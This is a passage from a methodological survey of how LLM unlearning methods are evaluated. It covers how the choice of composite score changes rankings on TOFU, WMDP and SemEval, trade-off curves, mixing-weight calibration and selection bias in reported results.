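Some studies combine ranks instead of scores. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) orders 12 methods on WMDP by their average rank on four measures. With ranks, a lead of a tenth of a point can count as much as a lead of 20 points, and the order of two methods can depend on which others are included. If X forgets more than Y and Y retains more than X, the two tie on average rank. X moves ahead if the study adds a third method that forgets more than Y but less than X and retains less than either.

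### How the choice of mean changes the verdict

The choice of mean matters most when a method does very well on either forgetting or retention and very badly on the other. In *MAAT*, Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2-3B on a set of facts and tried to remove half of them. One of their baselines, adapter negation, subtracts the whole weight update that taught the model the facts. It removed 99.8% of the facts to be forgotten but kept only 0.4% of the others. Another baseline trains only on the facts to be kept. The last three columns of the table combine the published percentages using different means.

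| Method | Forgotten | Kept | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 77.4 | 71.6 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Training on retained facts only | 77.4 | 35.2 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 60.1 |
| Adapter negation | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50.1 | 70.6 |

All three means put MAAT first because both its scores are fairly high. But adapter negation, which left almost none of the facts in the model, scores very low by the harmonic mean and comes a close second by the root mean square. The root mean square gives the larger score more weight, so a model with 0 on one part and 10 on the other gets 7.1, the same as a model with 7.1 on both.

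*UnlearningSoup* measures overall quality on TOFU by the root mean square of an erasing score and a retention score, each from 0 to 10. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an average of several gradient-difference models scored 8.26 for erasing and 4.76 for retention, while weighted gradient ascent scored 6.76 and 6.56. The root mean square ranks the less balanced averaged model higher, by 6.74 to 6.66, whereas the harmonic mean would rank it lower, by 6.04 to 6.66. Llama-3.2-3B with no unlearning has a root mean square of 5.57, almost as high as the 5.64 of its tuned gradient-difference version.

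If one method scores higher than another on every component, all these means rank it higher. The choice of mean can change their order only when each method beats the other on at least one component.

### OpenUnlearning's two rankings

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU's 10% task and ranked them twice, first by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility scores, then by the same mean without privacy. The forgetting score is high when little memorisation remains. The privacy score is high when attacks that try to detect the forget set in the training data give the same results on the unlearned model as on the retain model. The utility score covers general performance and fluency.

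| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | With privacy (rank) | Without privacy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (4) | 0.76 (2) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (5) | 0.14 (8) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (6) | 0.69 (4) |
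| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) |
| Gradient difference (GradDiff) | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |
| Retain model, for reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Removing privacy from the score drops SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, from first to sixth and raises GradDiff from last to first. Both rankings use the same models and differ only in the formula.

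The retain model, in the last row, is the outcome that unlearning aims for, so it should rank first. It does when the score includes privacy. Without privacy, it scores far below GradDiff and behind six of the eight methods, which is a reason to distrust that ranking. The paper's table makes this gap look smaller because it prints 0.58 for the retain model in both rankings. That is the score with privacy, and the score without it should be 0.47, the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99.

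The two-part score is flawed because its forgetting part has no upper target, so GradDiff scores higher for going far past the retain model's level.

The ranking that includes privacy is very sensitive to small changes in low privacy scores. When one of three parts is tiny, their harmonic mean is roughly three times that part, whatever the other two are. GradDiff's total of 0.009, for example, is three times its privacy score of 0.003. For AltPO, a small change in privacy affects the total about $(0.63/0.06)^2 \approx 110$ times as much as an equal change in forgetting. A change of 0.01 in AltPO's privacy score would move its total by about 0.02, which is more than the gap between fourth and seventh place, so the order of those four methods is close to arbitrary.

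Dorna and colleagues took their three-part procedure from the competition SemEval-2025 Task 4, which used the arithmetic mean for the final step. With that mean, SimNPO would still be first, at 0.65, but GradDiff would come second, at 0.59. The penalty for over-forgetting therefore depends on the type of mean as well as the privacy part. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes can give very different results, leave open which scheme is best, and publish all the models so that others can try their own schemes.

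### How tuning finds the blind spots

A combined score reflects only the components that go into it. Searching for the highest score can therefore select a configuration that improves those components by making something else worse that none of them measures. The longer the search, the more likely it is to find such a configuration.

The comparison above is an example, because Dorna and colleagues tuned every method on the score without privacy. The search for GradDiff therefore had no criterion for stopping at the retain model's level. A gentler configuration might have scored much better on privacy, so GradDiff's last place may reflect the tuning as much as the method.

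The statistical score in *UnlearningSoup* doesn't capture the quality of the text. The paper tuned seven methods by deviation score. On Llama-3.2-3B, weighted gradient ascent then had a better overall quality score (8.21) than LUNAR (7.36), the method Shen and colleagues proposed. But when a language model judged the answers to the forget questions for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness, weighted gradient ascent scored 0.37 and LUNAR scored 7.37. The statistical score can't distinguish a polite refusal from nonsense, since neither repeats the forgotten answer.

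The SemEval competition gives a fuller picture of a team working towards a composite. As Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe it, the final score was the average of three parts: a harmonic mean of 12 forgetting and retention measures, a privacy score, and MMLU accuracy. The privacy score was

$$1 - 2\,\lvert \mathrm{AUC} - 0.5\rvert$$

where the AUC measures how well an attacker can tell forgotten documents from ones the model never saw. At 0.5 the attacker is guessing, and the score reaches its maximum of 1.

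*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second. The team trained one model that forgot too much, with an AUC of 0.022, and one that forgot too little, with an AUC of 0.818, then merged their weights. The composite for five merging techniques ranged from 0.244 to 0.806. The best merge had an AUC of 0.501 on the team's own data, almost exactly the target of 0.5. But some mix of two such models is likely to have an AUC of 0.5, so reaching that value is weak evidence that the merged model resembles one that never saw the documents. When the organisers ran the code on private data, the privacy score fell from 0.997 to 0.048 and the composite from 0.806 to 0.487. Xu and colleagues suspect that differences between the two datasets caused the drop.

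They also report damage that the composite missed. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the model answered with a string of sixes. Its score on 50 common-knowledge questions dropped from 0.88 to 0.35, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 0.48. MMLU only requires picking a letter, and the 12 other measures concern documents from the competition, so no part of the composite tested free-form answers about general knowledge.

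Teams can also tune their methods to a floor. SemEval excluded any 7-billion-parameter model with MMLU accuracy below 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's accuracy. The submissions' accuracies fell into two clusters, one on each side of the floor, with most above it. The organisers take this as a sign that teams deliberately tuned their methods to stop before crossing it.

A component of the combined score can also hide failures on some types of question. Yagnik and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by type and found that "why" questions make up only 1.2% of TOFU, so a method could fail on all of them and lose about one point of average accuracy. On their own benchmark, where a fifth of the questions are "why" questions, MAAT's forgetting rate was 63% on those questions and at least 79% on every other type.

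One repair is to measure forgetting by distance from the retain model. *AI Engram* (2026) rescales exact memorisation in this way:

$$\frac{\lvert E_{\text{unlearned}} - E_{\text{retain}}\rvert}{\lvert E_{\text{original}} - E_{\text{retain}}\rvert}$$

In this formula, $E$ is the share of an answer's words that a model reproduces, and a score of zero is ideal. If the original model reproduces 100% and the retain model 60%, an unlearned model that reproduces 20% scores 1, the same as if nothing had been unlearned. *FIT to Forget* (2026) also compares with the retain model, but first takes the geometric mean of three measures. This can let errors cancel, so a model that has twice the retain model's value on one measure, half on another and matches it on the third would get a perfect score. Both fixes need a retain model, which developers usually lack.

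### The case for one number

These problems are reasons to choose a combined score carefully, but researchers still need one. A team with 27 configurations and two scores for each must pick one configuration. Without a formula, it picks by eye after seeing the results, so nobody can repeat the choice and the team is free to choose whatever trade-off looks best in the paper. A formula fixed in advance removes that freedom, even if the way it weighs forgetting against retention is debatable. Koh and colleagues define a combined measure to identify the best configuration. *FIT to Forget* argues more broadly that evaluation benefits from a single statistic, as long as no one component dominates it.

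Competitions also need a single score to rank entries. SemEval received over 100 submissions from 24 teams. The organisers sensibly ran each team's code on private forget and retain sets, and required a minimum MMLU accuracy as well as averaging the metrics. Without that minimum, a team called SHA256 would have won for the larger model. Its composite score was 0.711, against 0.706 for the eventual winner, but its MMLU accuracy was 0.275, barely above guessing. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) attributes part of the damage to the method running for too long, because the evaluation data was about twice the size of the public set.

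The organisers published the component scores, so anyone can check how much the ranking depends on the formula. If the final step had used a harmonic mean, the winner would still have come first, with 0.65, and SHA256 would have scored 0.52 even without a floor. Second-placed ZJUKLAB would have dropped to fourth among the official top five, with 0.12, because of its low privacy score.

According to *When unlearning is free* (2025), the 2023 NeurIPS competition on unlearning adjusted the forgetting score by the ratios of the unlearned model's accuracy to that of retrained models, on both retained and test data. It set a hard limit on running time instead of including speed in the score. With these ratios, a 1% relative loss of accuracy on the retained data cancels a 1% relative gain in forgetting.

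A company that will deploy the model may be able to state its own rate. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) describes how the equivalent score for classifiers allows for this, with a weight that comes from outside considerations. For unlearning, the weighted harmonic mean is

$$H_w = \frac{1}{w/E + (1-w)/R}$$

and its exchange rate is $\frac{w}{1-w}(R/E)^2$. A company removing knowledge of biological weapons might set $w = 0.75$. Model A then scores 0.83 and model B 0.66. A company that wants its assistant to stop repeating some outdated product details might set $w = 0.25$, which reverses the two scores. It may also decide that neither model is good enough to release, which a ranking can't express.

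Authors can't know how much retention their readers would trade for more forgetting. Publishing the forgetting and retention scores next to the combined score lets readers apply their own weights and requires no extra runs. Authors can also compute the combined score at two or three different weights. If the methods stay in the same order, the choice of formula hardly matters, but if the order changes, the ranking depends on a judgement about what to give up.

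## Trade-off curves and comparison at equal retention

A combined score fixes how forgetting is weighed against retention. A team can leave that weighting to readers by showing how much its method forgets at several levels of retention. This curve requires more models than a single score, and chance and selection can distort it too.

### Operating points and dominance

A model's operating point is its pair of scores for forgetting and retention. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The dominating model is preferable whatever weight someone gives to each score. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, call a model Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and they warn that such a model can still be useless. For example, the original model has forgotten nothing, but it is Pareto optimal if every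 other model retains less.

A method's trade-off curve shows the best forgetting it reaches at each level of retention. Suppose three methods start from a model that scores 64% on WMDP's biology questions and 58% on MMLU. The invented figures below are the lowest biology accuracy each method reaches at four levels of MMLU accuracy.

| MMLU accuracy, % | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
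| 57 | 52 | 40 | 35 |
| 56 | 46 | 36 | 34 |
| 54 | 38 | 31 | 33 |
| 50 | 30 | 27 | 32 |

If a paper publishes A's model from the bottom row, with 30% on biology, and B's from the second row, with 36%, method A seems to forget more. Neither model dominates the other, because B's model keeps six more points of MMLU accuracy. But B has the lower biology accuracy in every row, so A's apparent lead comes entirely from giving up more general knowledge.

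The curves of B and C cross at an MMLU accuracy of about 55%. C is better when the acceptable loss of MMLU accuracy is at most three points, and B is better when it is larger, so anyone ranking the two methods has to state the level of retention.

Measurement error can also make one model appear to dominate another. If two models are equally good and the errors in each model's two scores are independent, this will happen half the time.

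### Three ways to obtain a curve

The most direct way is to repeat the unlearning run with different values of a hyperparameter that controls its strength. Bu and colleagues sweep the weight $w$ in the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\ell_{\text{retain}} - (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{forget}}$$

With $w = 0$ this is gradient ascent, with $w = 0.5$ it is gradient difference with equal weights, and with $w = 1$ it is ordinary training on the retain set. In theory, the model that minimises this loss is Pareto optimal for any $w$ between 0 and 1, so sweeping $w$ should trace the trade-off curve. Bu and colleagues note that this holds only for the true minimum, which training may not reach. A minimum may not exist, because the forget loss has no upper limit. The result also applies only to the two losses, so a model that is Pareto optimal on loss can still be dominated on accuracy. A sweep is therefore a practical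 way to get a range of models, but they may not be the best the method can produce.

The hyperparameter search that Li and colleagues plotted for Zephyr-7B is an early example. RMU's published model dominates those of the three older methods, and the plot, which predates the final results, makes it less likely that a poor choice of published model for an older method explains this. The older methods' other candidates also either kept much of the hazardous knowledge or lost much of the general knowledge.

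A comparison on two axes can also miss serious damage. SCRUB's seven-point loss on MMLU looks moderate, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. Adding more scores exposes such damage but makes dominance rarer, since one model must then at least match the other on every score.

Saving checkpoints along a single run also gives a curve, and takes less compute. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for a method that uses reinforcement learning to make a model refuse questions about a chosen person and answer similar questions about others. Each point in its plot is one training step. The models start with nearly everything intact, then forget more and retain less as training goes on. Such a curve describes one run with one configuration. It also isn't quite the curve that shorter runs would give, because many training programs lower the learning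 rate towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint saved halfway has not been through that phase.

The remaining way is to mix the weights of the original and unlearned models, using the formula given earlier for moving an overshot model partway back. One unlearning run then gives as many points on the curve as the team wants to test.

How much time checkpoints and mixing save depends on the benchmark. At the speeds Ling and colleagues measured for RMU on Zephyr-7B, ten points from separate runs would take about 95 minutes and ten mixtures from one run about 82. The saving is small because evaluation takes most of the time. On TOFU with a small model, extraction strength takes seconds to compute, so mixing reduces the time for ten points from more than an hour and a half to less than eleven minutes.

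### Calibration by mixing weights

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, use mixing to compare methods at one level of retention. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the unlearning method as usual.
2. Mix the unlearned model with the original, giving weight $\alpha$ to the unlearned one.
3. Find the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixture keeps a fixed share of the original model's extraction strength on retain questions. The share is 95% for the small model Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B.
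4. Compare the mixtures' extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better.

The third step is a binary search. It starts at $\alpha = 0.5$, moves towards the unlearned model if retention is high enough and towards the original if not, and halves the remaining range each time. Ten tries fix $\alpha$ to within about 0.001. The search relies on retention falling steadily as $\alpha$ rises, which was roughly the case in their plots. The retain questions are 400 question-answer pairs that the unlearning runs did not use.

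Wang and colleagues considered tuning each method to the required retention instead. They rejected this because the tuning takes many runs, differs for every method, and often failed to reach the target even when it was intensive.

The table shows extraction strength for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% task. The original model scored 0.83 on the retain questions and 0.77 on the forget set.

| Method | Retain, before mixing | Forget, before mixing | Retain, after mixing | Forget, after mixing |
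|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The KL penalty penalizes changes to the model's word predictions on retained questions. Before mixing, NPO scored worst of the four methods on the forget set alone, and the other three scored perfectly. But gradient ascent and RMU had also destroyed the model's knowledge of the retained authors. After mixing, NPO was close to the best of the four, and the gradient ascent model had forgotten almost nothing.

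The four mixtures in the table do not have quite equal retention: they keep between 86% and 94% of the original score, although the target was at least 90%. This may be because the published search returns the last mixture it tried, even if that one failed the check. The difference matters because forgetting changes quickly in this range. For gradient ascent, each further 0.01 of retention between the 60% and 90% targets raised the forget score by nearly 0.02. Its higher retention could therefore explain about 0.1 of its disadvantage, far too little to move it from last place.

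The ranking also depends on the chosen level. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with targets of 40%, 60% and 90%. In their figures for Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent ranked third of six methods at the two lower targets and last at 90%, although they report that the order of the methods did not change. The table compares gradient ascent with preference optimisation, which trains the model to answer "I don't know".

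| Target | Gradient ascent: retain, forget | Preference optimisation: retain, forget |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.35, 0.12 | 0.31, 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.47, 0.16 | 0.48, 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.76, 0.70 | 0.77, 0.55 |

Gradient ascent does better than preference optimisation at 40% retention but worse at 90%, so their trade-off curves cross. Comparing them at 90% is reasonable, since few people would want a model that had lost most of its other knowledge, but the choice affects which method ranks higher.

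Calibration does not remove the need for tuning. Wang and colleagues used a retain weight of 2 for gradient difference on all three TOFU tasks. On the 5% task, gradient difference had a calibrated forget score of 0.34, the third best of the six. A weight of 4 would have given it the best score, 0.09. On the 10% task, raising the weight to 4 would have worsened the score from 0.10 to 0.32. They chose the settings using the same calibrated scores they report, so the usual selection bias applies.

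Mixing from one unlearned model also covers only one path through the space of possible models. When Wang and colleagues stopped the KL method after two passes through the data instead of five and then calibrated it, it scored 0.79 on the retain questions and 0.02 on the forget set, which dominates its result in the main comparison. A method that overshoots badly may look poor after mixing even though a shorter run would have done well, and this could apply to gradient ascent and RMU here. Mixing can also only restore retention, not lower it, so an unlearned model that kept 60% of its retained knowledge can't be compared with others at 40%.

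### Relying on extraction strength

The calibrated comparison uses extraction strength to measure both forgetting and retention, so its conclusions depend on how reliable that measure is. Wang and colleagues chose it after testing five candidates. They used each candidate to score many unlearned models before and after four kinds of attack, including jailbreaking prompts and brief retraining on the forget set, and checked how strongly the two sets of scores correlated. Extraction strength was the most robust overall, mainly because it was more stable under retraining and under attempts to read answers from the model's inner layers.

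This shows that the measure orders models consistently, but it can still miss knowledge that a model retains. Extraction strength counts an answer as recovered only if the model completes it word for word, so a model that gives the same fact in other words can score low both before and after an attack. Wang and colleagues partly address this by also reporting the measure on TOFU's paraphrased answers. For gradient difference on the 1% task, the calibrated forget score was 0.03 on the original wording. On the paraphrases it was 0.19, compared with 0.40 for the original model.

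Dorna and colleagues check whether a measure detects knowledge, not only whether it is stable. Their test of 12 metrics, described earlier, used 30 models trained on the forget set in various forms, such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 others trained on similar data without it. They also require that an unlearned model not recover the facts faster than a retain model when both train on the forget set. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap, separated the two groups of models with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, and scored only 0.48 out of 1 on the retraining test. Wang and colleagues also found ROUGE unreliable.

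Dorna and colleagues use extraction strength as only one part of their memorisation score. Another reason not to rely on extraction strength alone is that their retain model did not have the lowest memorisation. A calibrated comparison that ranks 0.00 above 0.05 may reward a model for forgetting more than it would have through retraining.

### Areas under the curve

Some papers summarize the trade-off curve by the area under it. Zhang and colleagues plot forgetting against retention on RWKU, a benchmark about real people such as Stephen King. They calculate the area using only points above a minimum retention, which they vary from 0.4 to 0.7 because they regard models below 0.4 as collapsed. Their method has the largest area at every minimum.

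Varying the minimum MMLU level is a useful check because it can change which method wins. In the invented table, with straight lines between the points, average biology accuracy over MMLU levels from 50% to 57% is 31.6% for method B and 33.1% for method C, so B forgets more. From 54% to 57%, the averages are 35.0% for B and 33.8% for C, so C forgets more. An area also gives equal weight to every retention level in the range, a weighting that few readers would choose.

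Connecting the measured points with straight lines assumes that models exist between them. This is harmless for many classifiers, because randomly choosing which of two models answers each question can produce any average score between theirs. For dangerous knowledge, random selection would be pointless, because a user could repeat the question until the less thoroughly unlearned model answered.

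The area under a trade-off curve can be misleading when it is computed from too few points. In *RULE*, the areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO fall to zero once the minimum retention reaches 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods fail under stricter requirements. But the main results table gives the two methods retention scores of 79.8% and 76.5%, well above every minimum. Perhaps each method had only one point left above the minimum, and a single point has no area under it. Readers can't check this because Zhang and colleagues don't explain which runs or checkpoints supplied the points, and the plots show no uncertainty.

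The paper's title says that the method achieves Pareto optimality. In the main results table, two of its three versions are undominated, but so are six of the nine versions of older methods. The best-balanced new version scores 27.4% on the forgotten person and 73.9% on neighbouring topics, compared with 40.1% and 76.5% for SimNPO. It therefore forgets 12.7 points more and retains 2.6 points less. That trade is attractive for most purposes, but only a comparison at equal retention would show how much of the gain comes from the method itself.

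### Printing the undominated points

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) gives numerical values for its undominated points. Its method, GraphSU, extends forgetting from the listed examples to related ones. The main comparison includes only models with a perplexity of at most 10 on retained answers, but an appendix drops that limit. The table shows the undominated models when GPT-2 Medium is made to forget complete TOFU answers. Leakage is the share of prompts for which the model's answer closely matches the forgotten one.

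| Method | Leakage, % | Perplexity on retained answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.9 | 1.24 |
| SELU | 92.9 | 1.29 |
| GraphSU | 46.8 | 3.27 |
| GRU | 38.1 | 79.11 |

Readers can use these figures to apply their own perplexity limit. GraphSU has the least leakage under any limit from 5 to 50, as the paper points out. Under a limit of 3, SELU would have the least, although it has forgotten very little, and with no limit GRU would. GraphSU's perplexity of 3.27 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 31%, compared with 78% for SELU, so GraphSU's forgetting clearly makes the model worse at prediction. A limit of 10 would allow that probability to fall to 10%.

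Each of the four methods has only one point, which is not enough to show its trade-off curve. GRU's model is clearly too damaged to use, but a gentler GRU run, or a mixture of that model with the original, might have come close to GraphSU's point or surpassed it. Calibration by mixing would have tested this without new training.

The points also depend heavily on the prompts. On the standard prompts, which follow fixed templates, GraphSU leaked on 46.8% and a version that trained only on the listed examples leaked on 93.3%. In a separate test, another language model wrote 736 free-form questions about the same facts without seeing the templates. By the same leakage measure, GraphSU leaked on 93.5% of these questions and the other version on 96.2%. Other ways of detecting leakage found a larger benefit on the free-form questions, of 12 to 14 points, with intervals that exclude zero. GraphSU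 therefore probably helps, but by much less than its place on the original plot suggests.

### A curve with held-out points and intervals

A team that draws its curve through the best test results picks the lowest-scoring candidate at every level of retention. If 27 candidates are spread over five levels, each level has about five. When those five are equally good and their errors are independent, the one with the lowest score looks 1.5 points better than it is on WMDP's biology questions, and more than 5 points better on a test of 100 questions. This bias is smaller than the bias from picking the lowest of all 27, but it lowers the whole curve.

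Validation questions fix this in the same way as they do for a single model:

1. Fix several retention floors in advance, for example MMLU accuracies of 57%, 56%, 54%, 52% and 50%.
2. For each floor, use validation questions to find the configuration with the least remaining knowledge among those that pass.
3. Run each chosen configuration again with several new unlearning seeds.
4. Score all of these models on test questions for both forgetting and retention, and plot them where they land.

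A model chosen for a retention floor of 54% may score 53.5% on the test questions. The team should plot it at 53.5%, because moving or dropping it would make the test results part of the selection. If one chosen model turns out to dominate another, the team should likewise plot both as measured.

Each point needs an interval in both directions, although most of the uncertainty is in forgetting, because MMLU has far more questions than half of WMDP's biology test. The points on a curve share their test questions, and a hard set of questions will lower all of them together. The individual intervals therefore say little about whether one method beats another. It is better to calculate the difference between two methods at a fixed retention level:

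1. For each seed, read off both curves' forget accuracy at that level, interpolating between neighbouring points.
2. Subtract one from the other, and average the differences over the seeds.
3. Resample the seeds and the test questions many times, using the same questions for both methods, and repeat the calculation each time.

The middle 95% of the results then gives an interval that accounts for error from both questions and seeds. With only three seeds, the interval will tend to be too narrow, for the reasons given earlier.

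For RMU on Zephyr-7B, a search over 27 configurations with full evaluation takes a little over four hours. Running each of the five chosen configurations with five new seeds takes about four more. Comparing seven methods this way would take more than two days on one GPU, which is practical for a model of this size. For larger models, a team could use two retention floors instead of five and use the saved runs for more seeds. Two floors are enough to reveal many crossings between curves, but more than one run per point is needed to tell whether a crossing is just variation between seeds.
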